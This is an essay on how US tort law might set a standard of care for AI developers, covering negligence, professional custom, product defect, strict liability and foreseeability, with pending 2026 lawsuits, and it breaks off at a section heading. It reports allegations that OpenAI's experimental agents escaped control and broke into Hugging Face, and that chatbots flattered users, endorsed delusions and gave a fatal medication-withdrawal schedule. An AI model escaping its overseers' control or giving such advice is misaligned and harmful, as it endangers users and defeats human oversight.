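# Setting a legal standard of care for AI systems that nobody fully understands

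## What a standard of care is and why AI makes it hard to set

A standard of care is the level of caution that the law requires of people whose conduct may injure others. When a driver hits a pedestrian, or a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, a court compares what the defendant did with that level. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in an injury, the conduct in question is that of the developer, the firm that trained the AI model, and the deployer, the firm that offers it to users. Often one company is both, as OpenAI is with the chatbot ChatGPT. A court has to decide how careful such a company should have been, and a regulator who hopes to prevent the injury has to decide this before it happens, with less information.

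In the United States, the standard of care belongs mainly to negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care they owed. Judges developed this law case by case in each state, so the details vary, but the outline is much the same everywhere.

### The parts of a negligence claim

The injured person (the plaintiff) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi considers how these elements apply to AI. Duty is seldom hard to prove, because courts now tend to define it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. But a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and people generally have no duty to stop a third person from doing harm.

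Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. The usual standard is reasonable care, which is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's place. A jury usually decides what that was. Inexperience does not lower the standard. A newly licensed teenager must drive as carefully as a professional racing driver, and Choi argues that, by the same logic, an unpaid hobbyist who trains AI models must know what any prudent modeller would know.

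Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. If a driverless car hits a highway barrier, few people will doubt that the automated driving caused the crash, but the developer may still argue that the extra safety measure the plaintiff proposes would not have prevented it. Bodily injury and harm to property plainly count as damage, while emotional distress alone often does not. Courts have relaxed that limit somewhat, but it matters for chatbots because much of the harm people attribute to them is psychological.

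*United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a 1947 case about a sunken barge, shows how the parts fit together and gave lawyers their best-known statement of the standard. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York with five other barges moored outside her. Her attendant, called a bargee, had gone ashore the evening before. Men from a tug readjusted her lines, the lines failed, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Judge Learned Hand considered the hole and the sinking separately. The owner could recover in full for the hole, because the tug's men would have ignored the bargee, so his absence didn't cause the breakaway. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called the tugs, whose pumps could have kept her afloat. If leaving the barge unattended was careless, the owner would have to bear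 a third of the damage from the sinking.

Was it careless? Hand thought no general rule could settle the matter, because the care an owner owes depends on three things that change with the place and the hour: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

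B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This is the Hand formula. Hand put no figures into it. He reasoned from the short January days and from a wartime harbour in which crews were shifting barges constantly and in haste, and he set against this the fact that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. His conclusion was narrow: the owner should have had a man aboard during the working hours of daylight.

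### Fault, rules and defects

Courts judge negligence after an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but there is no negligence claim because there is nothing to compensate. A legislature writes traffic rules beforehand, and the police can enforce them even on an empty road. If the driver does hit someone, breaking the rule may be enough to prove the breach, which lawyers call negligence per se. This difference in timing is awkward for AI because a jury will have the harmful conversation in front of it, while a regulator must specify the precaution without knowing which conversation will do the harm.

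Besides negligence, a defendant may face products liability or strict liability. Products liability holds sellers responsible for harm from defective products, and the court examines the product more than the seller's conduct. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) lists the three defects that courts recognise: an error in manufacture, an unsafe design, and a failure to warn. Strict liability makes the defendant pay regardless of how much care it took. The textbook case is a soda bottle that explodes because of a production fault. Scholars disagree about which of these regimes should govern AI, and most plaintiffs so far have pleaded several at once.

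### Why developers often cannot explain an answer

Negligence law depends on someone being able to examine what the defendant did and say what a careful person would have done instead. This is usually feasible with conventional software because a programmer writes each instruction. If a hospital pump delivers ten times the right dose, an engineer can often find the faulty line of code and perhaps identify who wrote it.

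To make a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, a developer writes a training program. The program gives the model an enormous quantity of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and after each batch of predictions slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the predictions better. Later rounds of training reward the replies that human raters or other AI models rate more highly. No engineer chooses the value of any of these numbers, and none of them is a rule for how to answer a frightened teenager. When a reply goes wrong, the engineers can inspect every number and still not know why. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, can trace some of the internal patterns that contribute to an answer, but they cannot yet give a complete account of any answer.

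A model can learn a rule that nobody gave it, as in an older medical example that Rich Caruana and colleagues made well known. Researchers had trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model rated patients with asthma as safer than the rest. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had rushed them into intensive care. A doctor who relied on the prediction and sent them home might have killed some of them. Selbst points out that a doctor had a fair chance of catching this mistake, since asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing. But people buy machine learning largely to find connections that no doctor would think of, and when a model relies on one of these, a doctor cannot tell from its recommendation whether or where it has gone wrong.

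The developer's ignorance has limits, however. Its staff chose the training text, decided which replies to reward, ran some tests and skipped others, and saw the results before release. A court can examine these human decisions, most of which are documented, even when nobody can explain why the system gave a particular answer.

### Why the same model answers people differently

A language model can respond differently to different users, unlike a brake pedal, which works the same way for every driver. Its reply depends on all the text it receives: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's exact wording, any stored information about the user, and the conversation so far. Developers also commonly add some randomness to the selection among likely next words, so the same question can produce different answers. One person who asks how to come off a medicine may be told to see a doctor,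 while another who words the question differently, or asks it after an hour of friendly talk, may be given a timetable for stopping.

The length of a conversation matters because each exchange becomes part of the input to the next. By the four-hundredth message, the model is responding to a text that no tester wrote. Some users send far more messages than that. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini within about three months of first using it heavily. The plaintiffs in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of suits against OpenAI, object in particular to a memory feature that kept intimate details about users. Such a feature makes each user's ChatGPT increasingly different from other users'.

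A developer may truthfully report that its model handled a dangerous question well in every test, and the plaintiff may still produce a genuine transcript in which the model handled the same question badly.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

To use Hand's formula, a court needs at least a rough idea of P and L. Suppose a harbour company has moored its barges with the same kind of rope for thirty winters. It faces ordinary risk, because it cannot know whether a rope will break tonight but does know how often ropes break in a gale and what a loose barge tends to cost. Now suppose the company switches to a new synthetic rope that has never been through a winter. It does not know how likely the rope is to fail, and it cannot be sure it has thought of every way the rope might fail, which may include softening in spilt oil as well as snapping in the wind. This is deep uncertainty, in which the probabilities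 of the outcomes, and perhaps some of the outcomes themselves, are unknown.

AI developers face both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. A developer can put ten thousand test questions to a model and count the bad answers, which makes part of the problem an ordinary risk. When chatbots first reached the public, the effect of months of nightly conversation on a lonely or delusional person was much closer to deep uncertainty. This gap in knowledge is more serious because so many people use the systems. Counsel for the ChatGPT plaintiffs cite OpenAI's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and at that scale a failure too rare to appear in testing can still injure a considerable number of people. Deep uncertainty makes it harder to show how much care was enough, but it does not by itself excuse anyone from taking care. Judge Hand applied his test without figures, and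 an inexpensive precaution against a death may be worth taking at almost any probability.

### Selbst's doubt that AI will become familiar

In 2020 Selbst doubted that the law would adapt to AI as it is usually said to have adapted to earlier technologies. In the usual account, a new technology injures people in new ways, and at first nobody has any intuition about what counts as careless. As cases accumulate, the industry settles on good practice and juries learn to recognise bad practice. Selbst was concerned with careless users of tools that make recommendations to a doctor, a driver or a financial adviser, but his reasons also apply to developers.

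Selbst began with opacity, which trade secrecy makes worse. Outsiders do not learn how a company's systems tend to fail, an expert from a rival firm knows nothing about the data or the testing, and, unlike with an engine, taking the product apart reveals very little. The second problem was context. Selbst expected firms to train their tools on local data, so each version would make its own mistakes and the law would have no common pattern to use. Finally, AI changes quickly, and by the time courts had worked out what reasonable use looked like, the technology might have changed. He concluded that negligence law might fail to adapt unless legislation required AI to be interpretable and transparent, and he suggested a public collection of case studies of AI failures to speed up learning.

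His argument has held up only in part. The fragmentation he feared has not happened with chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use a handful of them, so similar failures can recur in public. The ChatGPT plaintiffs allege the same traits across their suits, including flattery and the imitation of human feeling, though their lawyers had a reason to stress the likeness because they were asking the court to handle the suits together. He seems to have been closer to right about secrecy. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas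 with blog posts and redacted messages.

### The lawsuits pending in late 2026

Judges will have to rule while researchers are still working on these problems. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI and recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them. Some plaintiffs lost a child or another relative, and others say ChatGPT harmed them. They allege that OpenAI released an unreasonably dangerous product without reasonable safety testing and without warning people. Their lawyers told the court that litigation of this kind has a "paucity of appellate authority", meaning that higher courts have given trial judges little guidance.

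Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen more suits filed on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts were set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The attorneys general mostly allege deception, saying that OpenAI called its products safe when it had no basis for doing so. California's suit concerns a cyberattack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's experimental agents got out onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not negligence, but the suit raises the central puzzle of a negligence case. The state alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true if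 a developer can foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act.

The private suits test different parts of the law. The girl's lawyers in the Gemini case plead negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI disputes foreseeability and duty in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Other plaintiffs want courts to act before an injury occurs. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a November suit that asks a court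 to halt further development at five leading companies.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among the San Francisco plaintiffs. His father told the broadcaster KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's ChatGPT sessions, and that these conversations led his son to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on December 1, 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

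## Choosing the yardstick: reasonable care, professional custom, product defect or strict liability

Even if the parents of the woman with epilepsy prove that ChatGPT wrote her a timetable for stopping her medicine, OpenAI's liability will depend on the yardstick the court uses. A jury might ask what a prudent developer would have done, or what other developers actually do. It might ask whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about medicines more often than pharmacists and rival chatbots do, or whether OpenAI could have designed a safer chatbot. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay because its system caused the death, whatever the answers to these questions. Each yardstick has defenders, and much of their disagreement is about how much a court can find out when nobody can explain the system.

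### Ordinary reasonable care

Courts will apply negligence by default. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only form of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing law (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Most AI liability scholars want to replace negligence, but he defends it and proposes some fixes.

He starts from the range of things that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can do. The developer of a model that only reads X-rays can anticipate most of the ways it might fail. Nobody can do that for a model that writes software for one user and counsels a widower for another. Rules made for a particular kind of danger, such as a faulty consumer product, will fit some of these uses and miss others. A general duty to take care also covers a developer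 that lets thieves copy its model, gives the model away for anyone to modify, or runs it carelessly on its own premises. A model can cause harm without being released, as OpenAI's unreleased agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan relies most on an argument about benefits for which the developer is never paid. One of his examples is a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. He gives no figures, but suppose that a million such answers are worth $5 million to the people who get them and earn the developer $200,000. Suppose too that the answers cause $1 million of harm even with every sensible precaution in place. The public is $4 million better off on balance, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $800,000, and so would have reason to make the chatbot refuse the questions. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it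 left out a precaution worth taking, so it can keep answering. Ramakrishnan also expects full liability to distort developers' choice of customers, pushing them towards businesses and away from the general public, which includes many people with mental illness.

Ramakrishnan tests the point on two conversations about suicide. In one, the model encourages a user to die or endorses a delusion that makes death seem necessary, and he thinks the family should perhaps recover without proving fault. In the other, a lawyer truthfully tells the model that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases with it, and later kills himself using something he learned. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer automatically liable for that death. A court applying negligence can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the developer had good reason to let its model talk that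 way.

Negligence law is reluctant to compensate purely emotional or purely financial harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress, the victim may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem. He would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The plaintiff must also prove what the developer did wrong, which is difficult. For plain malfunctions, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer the developer's fault from the model's behaviour.

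Ramakrishnan concedes that juries also make mistakes and that a developer may settle a case it deserved to win. But he notes that judges can stop weak claims by ruling that there was no duty, or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. The jury in the epilepsy case would compare the danger with the burden of a particular precaution, such as a check on answers about stopping anti-seizure drugs. It would not have to weigh one death against all the good ChatGPT does, though the burden would include any useful answers the check blocked.

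### What other developers do

A developer accused of carelessness will often reply that it did what everyone else in the industry does. American courts have distrusted that reply since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case decided by Judge Learned Hand, who also decided *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Forecasts of the storm had gone out by radio, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply one. Hand still held the owner responsible, because a receiver cost little and a tow of barges was helpless in a storm. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

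Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may reject. Evidence of industry practice can also help a plaintiff, because a defendant will struggle to call a precaution impractical if even one rival already uses it.

Doctors and lawyers are the main exception. When a patient sues a surgeon, the jury generally asks whether the surgeon departed from the customary practice of surgeons, and it cannot decide that the practice itself was careless. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains how this customary care standard works and when it is justified. The patient normally needs an expert witness to prove the custom, and in many states must file a certificate from a member of the profession before the claim can proceed. A doctor may follow a minority school of thought. In return, a professional cannot use a contract to escape malpractice liability. The standard may be stricter or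 more lenient than the one a jury would set. Choi also denies that it is a reward for prestige or long training, since courts first applied it to doctors when medicine was badly organised and poorly regarded.

He would use it for an occupation that meets three conditions:

- the science is so uncertain that practitioners must rely heavily on judgement;
- bad outcomes are bound to happen even in competent hands;
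- society needs the service despite those outcomes.

AI work meets the first condition for now, though less clearly than ordinary programming does. Developers choose a model's structure and the settings that govern its training largely by trial and error. Much of the remaining work is routine or follows established mathematics, and Choi expects experts to agree on standards for it sooner than they have for conventional software. He has little doubt that AI work meets the second condition, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong. The case fails on the third condition. In 2024 he did not think AI services were essential, and he compared them to flying in the 1930s, when American legal scholars classed aviation as ultrahazardous and would have made operators pay for damage regardless of fault. He also doubted that an occupation should govern itself when many of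 its leaders were warning that it could not.

Choi concludes that strict liability should apply for now. Once AI is part of ordinary life, he would apply customary care to the parts of the work where experts still disagree and reasonable care to the parts where they agree. However, Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) presents him as an advocate of malpractice law for AI developers, and Ramakrishnan lists him among those who suggest a professional standard. The confusion is understandable, because after examining the first two conditions, and before reaching the third, Choi does say that the case leans towards professional treatment.

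That third condition is also the most likely to change over time. Choi described AI models as "only beginning to be ushered into common use", which no longer fits a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT. Widespread use doesn't make a service essential, and few people depend on a chatbot as they depend on a hospital. But if judges came to see AI as essential, Choi's reasoning would lead them away from strict liability and, wherever experts still disagreed, towards deference to the industry.

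Rebecca Crootof's 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates what that deference could mean. In March 2023 OpenAI described the harms it expected from its technology and its efforts to reduce them. A jury applying reasonable care could find those efforts inadequate, or decide that OpenAI should not have released the system so widely. Under a customary standard, OpenAI could answer that it was doing more than most comparable companies, and this might be a complete defence. Crootof also worries that an early precedent on which standard applies would be hard to undo, since judges make that choice, whereas juries decide what was reasonable afresh in each case.

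In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes creating a profession of AI engineers by requiring a licence to build commercial AI products, with standard training, binding technical and ethical rules, and loss of the licence for serious failures. She sees the field's youth and lack of agreed standards, which make Choi hesitate, as reasons to start. Medicine was in a worse state in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and it reformed itself after a wave of malpractice suits. Her main example of what unlicensed engineers do is the rush of AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review she cites examined 62 models for detecting the disease or predicting its course from chest images and found none fit for clinical use.

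In her scheme, conscientious engineers can cite customary care as a defence in court, even if they hold a respectable minority view, and as a ground for refusing an employer's order to cut corners, much as a doctor can refuse to see twice as many patients in a day. But the protection is only as good as the custom. A handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they are racing one another. If all of them test in haste, hasty testing is the custom, and a court bound to respect custom could not reject it as inadequate, as Hand did in the case about the radios. Licensing might change the custom in time, but a judge hearing a case now has no licensing board to consult and few settled practices to enforce.

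### How often other systems and people cause harm

A court could assess an AI system's results rather than the developer's conduct. Sharkey describes Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge a computer as if it were a reasonable person doing the same job. Choi cites Mark Geistfeld's related suggestion that the maker of a driverless car might escape liability if the car was at least twice as safe as a human driver. Such tests suit opaque systems because people can count crashes without knowing why they happened.

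Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks a human benchmark sets the bar too low, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Nobody would praise a pocket calculator for making no more mistakes than a careful clerk. Comparing an AI system only with other AI systems often fails too, because there may be too few of them to give a meaningful average. He therefore combines the two groups. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone, human and machine, who does the same kind of thing:

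combined rate = (injuries caused by people + injuries caused by AI) ÷ (activity by people + activity by AI)

Suppose human drivers cover 900 million miles in a year and injure 900 people, or 1 per million miles. Driverless cars cover 100 million miles and injure 40, or 0.4 per million. The combined rate is 940 injuries over 1,000 million miles, or 0.94 per million. A new driverless car that injures 0.97 people per million miles is safer than the human average but still negligent, because it exceeds the combined rate. One that injures 0.6 passes easily. If driverless cars come to cover 900 million of the 1,000 million miles while both groups' rates stay the same, the combined rate drops to 0.46, and the car that passed at 0.6 fails. The standard tightens as safer systems spread, without anyone having to rewrite it.

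Diamantis says the rule would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. But that depends on whom a system replaces. The car with a rate of 0.97 would prevent some injuries if it replaced only human drivers, yet it would count as negligent under the rule.

Chatbots pose a more basic problem, because nobody records how often a conversation about medicines ends in injury, whether the adviser is a pharmacist, a friend or a machine. With cars, miles are easy to count and crashes get reported. Even if such records existed for conversations, lawyers would argue over which of these advisers was doing "the same kind of thing" as ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan objects to all proposals of this kind on legal grounds, arguing that if a company must answer for its model's "negligence" however careful its staff were, the rule is a form of strict liability.

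### A defect in the product

Sharkey would build on products liability because she expects it to reveal information about dangers while regulators are still working out what to require. She compares AI to fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. When fracking was new, nobody knew enough about its dangers to write good rules in advance. She thinks lawsuits work well in such periods because injured people come forward and companies have reason to investigate.

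Sharkey would have courts ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, the party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. She illustrates this with a 2019 Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, about makers of equipment such as pumps and turbines to which someone else later added asbestos parts. The justices split six to three over whether the equipment makers had to warn of the asbestos, but both sides asked who was better placed to give the warning. Sharkey treats a chatbot's user somewhat like the firm that added the asbestos, because the user also contributes to the product after its maker releases it. A court can then decide whether the user or the developer was better placed to prevent the harm without tracing how the model produced its reply. If the user were a frightened patient with epilepsy, the court would probably choose the developer.

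The usual test for a defective design is the risk-utility test, which weighs the design's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of a safer one. A stricter version requires the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected", and it is in effect the Hand formula applied to a product. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

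It can work without an explanation of the model. The parents' expert might propose a version of ChatGPT that refuses to write withdrawal timetables for anti-seizure drugs, ask both versions the same thousand questions and count the dangerous replies. It would be harder to show that the change did not make other answers worse, because nobody can predict from first principles what retraining a model will do. The expert would have to test for that too, which would require access to OpenAI's model.

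Choi complains that this approach examines the product and neglects the people who made it. Sharkey replies that a plaintiff can still use the developer's decisions as evidence, including its choice of settings, how it cleaned the data and which tests it skipped. Ramakrishnan raises a harder objection. Products liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it does not cover stolen models, models that cause harm inside the company, or many of the models that developers give away. He also thinks that its focus on finished products and their buyers could lead a jury to undervalue careful procedures and the interests of third parties. He reports that no state court in the United States has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so it is unsettled whether products liability applies even to chatbots. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive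 settles that question there by counting software, including AI, as a product.

### Liability however much care was taken

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that negligence law may fail to hold AI developers liable because the plaintiff must name a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model behave reliably, a developer can take every known precaution, release a dangerous system anyway and owe nothing to the people it injures. Weil would have courts treat building and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. Courts would then not need to decide what care was possible. The developer, which knows its models better than any juror does, would have to weigh all the harm a model might cause when choosing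 precautions and deciding whether to release it. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, Weil would add punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller but a catastrophe nearly happened.

The English case *Powell v. Fall* (1880) illustrates the moral idea behind strict liability. Sparks from a steam traction engine burned a haystack, and the court made the owner pay without proof of carelessness. It reasoned that the owner could pay for the damage if the engine earned enough, and that the public was better off without an engine that didn't.

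Ramakrishnan replies that a machine may be worth far more to the public than to its owner, as in the example of the medicine doses. He points to vaccines, whose makers seem to have cut production or left the market because of lawsuits. Weil answers that the government should pay developers directly for benefits they cannot charge for. But a general subsidy would not change how a chatbot handles a particular question, because the developer could take the money and still have the chatbot refuse. The payment would have to reward the answer itself, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could run such a scheme for a technology with so many uses. His argument seems stronger than Weil's for everyday advice, but it is a weaker reply to Weil on a system that might do enormous harm and that nobody knows how to make safe.

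Strict liability also leaves courts with hard questions about causation and scope. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches a beginner enough programming to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that misdiagnoses a patient after a university adapts it carelessly. Neither harm would have happened without the original model, yet few people would think its developer should pay automatically. A court could confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but negligence would then still govern nearly all the injuries that people now bring to court. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

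Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, prefers to limit liability without fault by type of injury. He would apply it to some physical harms where consumers cannot realistically protect themselves and the developer can insure against the remaining risk and include the cost in its price. His model is workers' compensation, in which officials award fixed sums regardless of fault. Victims would give up their right to sue under state law.

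A legal system can use several yardsticks at once. Sharkey has moved in this direction, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different harms. Crootof makes a similar point about medicine, where a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong pills by mistake can face the ordinary standard of care, while a professional standard governs harder decisions.

### What judges and juries have decided so far

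*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first American ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to accept the defendants' argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

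The ruling decided less than some commentary implies. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Judge Conway did not find that the app was defective, that anyone had been careless or that the app had caused the boy's death. Her view of Florida law also does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so an appeal will not clarify matters.

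Juries have gone further with social media. Sharkey recounts that in 2023 Google's lawyer told the Supreme Court she was worried about claims over design choices, not defamation claims. That worry proved justified on March 25, 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* reports that the jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* (Jones, 2026) reports that the jury also found the companies had failed to warn users, and that Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million.

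In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial for Google and Meta. The companies had relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), Kuhl said that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jury to ignore content. She also rejected a free-speech defence, the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports. Both companies planned to appeal.

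People often mention this verdict together with one from New Mexico the day before, in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children and misleading the public about safety. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, the New Mexico jury applied the state's Unfair Practices Act and found "an unconscionable trade practice". Because that was not a negligence case, it offers little guidance on how much care a developer owes.

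The Stanford commentary overstates the similarity between the two Meta cases and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which an insurer accuses ChatGPT's maker of practising law without a licence, when it describes their legal positions as identical. The New Mexico case rested on a statute, and the products also differ. Engineers at Meta chose to make the feed scroll without end. Some chatbot features are also design choices, including memory of past conversations and the absence of an age check, and the Los Angeles verdict should help plaintiffs who attack them. But advice such as the withdrawal timetable emerges from training, and a plaintiff who challenges it still has to find a human decision or a safer alternative to put before the jury.

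### What each yardstick requires a court to know

| Yardstick | What the court must know | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | What harm the developer should have expected, which precautions were available, and what each would have cost, including useful answers lost | Why the model gave the harmful answer, if a known precaution would have stopped it |
| Customary professional care | Whether AI development counts as a profession, what its competent members do, and whether the defendant did it | Whether the custom is sensible |
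| Comparison with people and other AI | Who does the same kind of task, how often they do it, and how often injury follows | How the system works and how careful its developer was |
| Product defect (risk-utility test) | Whether the system is a product, how dangerous and how useful its design is, and usually whether a safer design was practical | Why the safer design works, if tests show that it does |
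| Strict liability | Whether the system caused the harm, and whether the harm is of a kind the rule covers | What precautions were possible and whether the developer took them |

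## Deciding what the developer should have foreseen

Under most of these standards, a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI might say that no one foresaw ChatGPT giving that timetable to that woman with epilepsy. Her parents might reply that anyone would expect a chatbot to sometimes give dangerous advice about medicines. Both would be right, and the outcome may depend on which description of the danger the court adopts.

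### Where foreseeability enters a negligence case

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines the three stages at which foreseeability arises in American negligence law. One is when a judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. In the classic case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to everyone else and that courts should deal with remote consequences later in the analysis. Courts still disagree about this. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, but most states have kept it, and many judges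 look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury.

At the breach stage, a jury considers how likely and how serious an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person at the time (Hand's P and L). The jury must avoid hindsight, but it need not find that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same danger.

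The third stage is proximate cause, which concerns whether the injury was too remote from the conduct. The jury usually asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A plaintiff can still lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the identity of the victim was too surprising.

### How the description of the harm can decide the case

Two British cases show how much can depend on the way judges describe a danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords (then the highest British court) allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten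 chemicals, which erupted a minute or two afterwards and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected the injured man's claim. It held that a splash was foreseeable but that an eruption was a different kind of accident. He would probably have won if the judges had described the danger as "burns from hot liquid".

The epilepsy case can also be described in different ways. A narrow description is that one version of ChatGPT responded to one woman's exact words with a certain sequence of doses, which she followed until she had a fatal seizure. No tester could have predicted that. Its probability was close to zero, so under Hand's formula hardly any precaution would have been worth its cost. A judge who required the particular injury to be foreseeable might dismiss the claim before it reached a jury.

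The risk can also be described more broadly. People with chronic illnesses will ask a popular chatbot how to stop their medicines, some of the replies will be wrong, and some people will follow them. Pharmacists know that stopping an anti-seizure drug the wrong way can kill. With hundreds of millions of users, the chance that this will happen to somebody is high, which makes a precaution much easier to justify.

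The description of the danger can also be too broad. It is always foreseeable that "AI may hurt someone", so accepting that description would eliminate the foreseeability requirement. The precaution that the plaintiff proposes is a sensible guide to how specific the description should be. For example, a check on answers about stopping anti-seizure drugs would work without anyone knowing which patient would ask or what doses the model would suggest, so the court can describe the danger as harmful advice about stopping those drugs.

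Judge Conway described the risk broadly in the Character.AI case. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public. She relied on the mother's many allegations that the companies knew of the dangers.

### Abungu's argument from design choices

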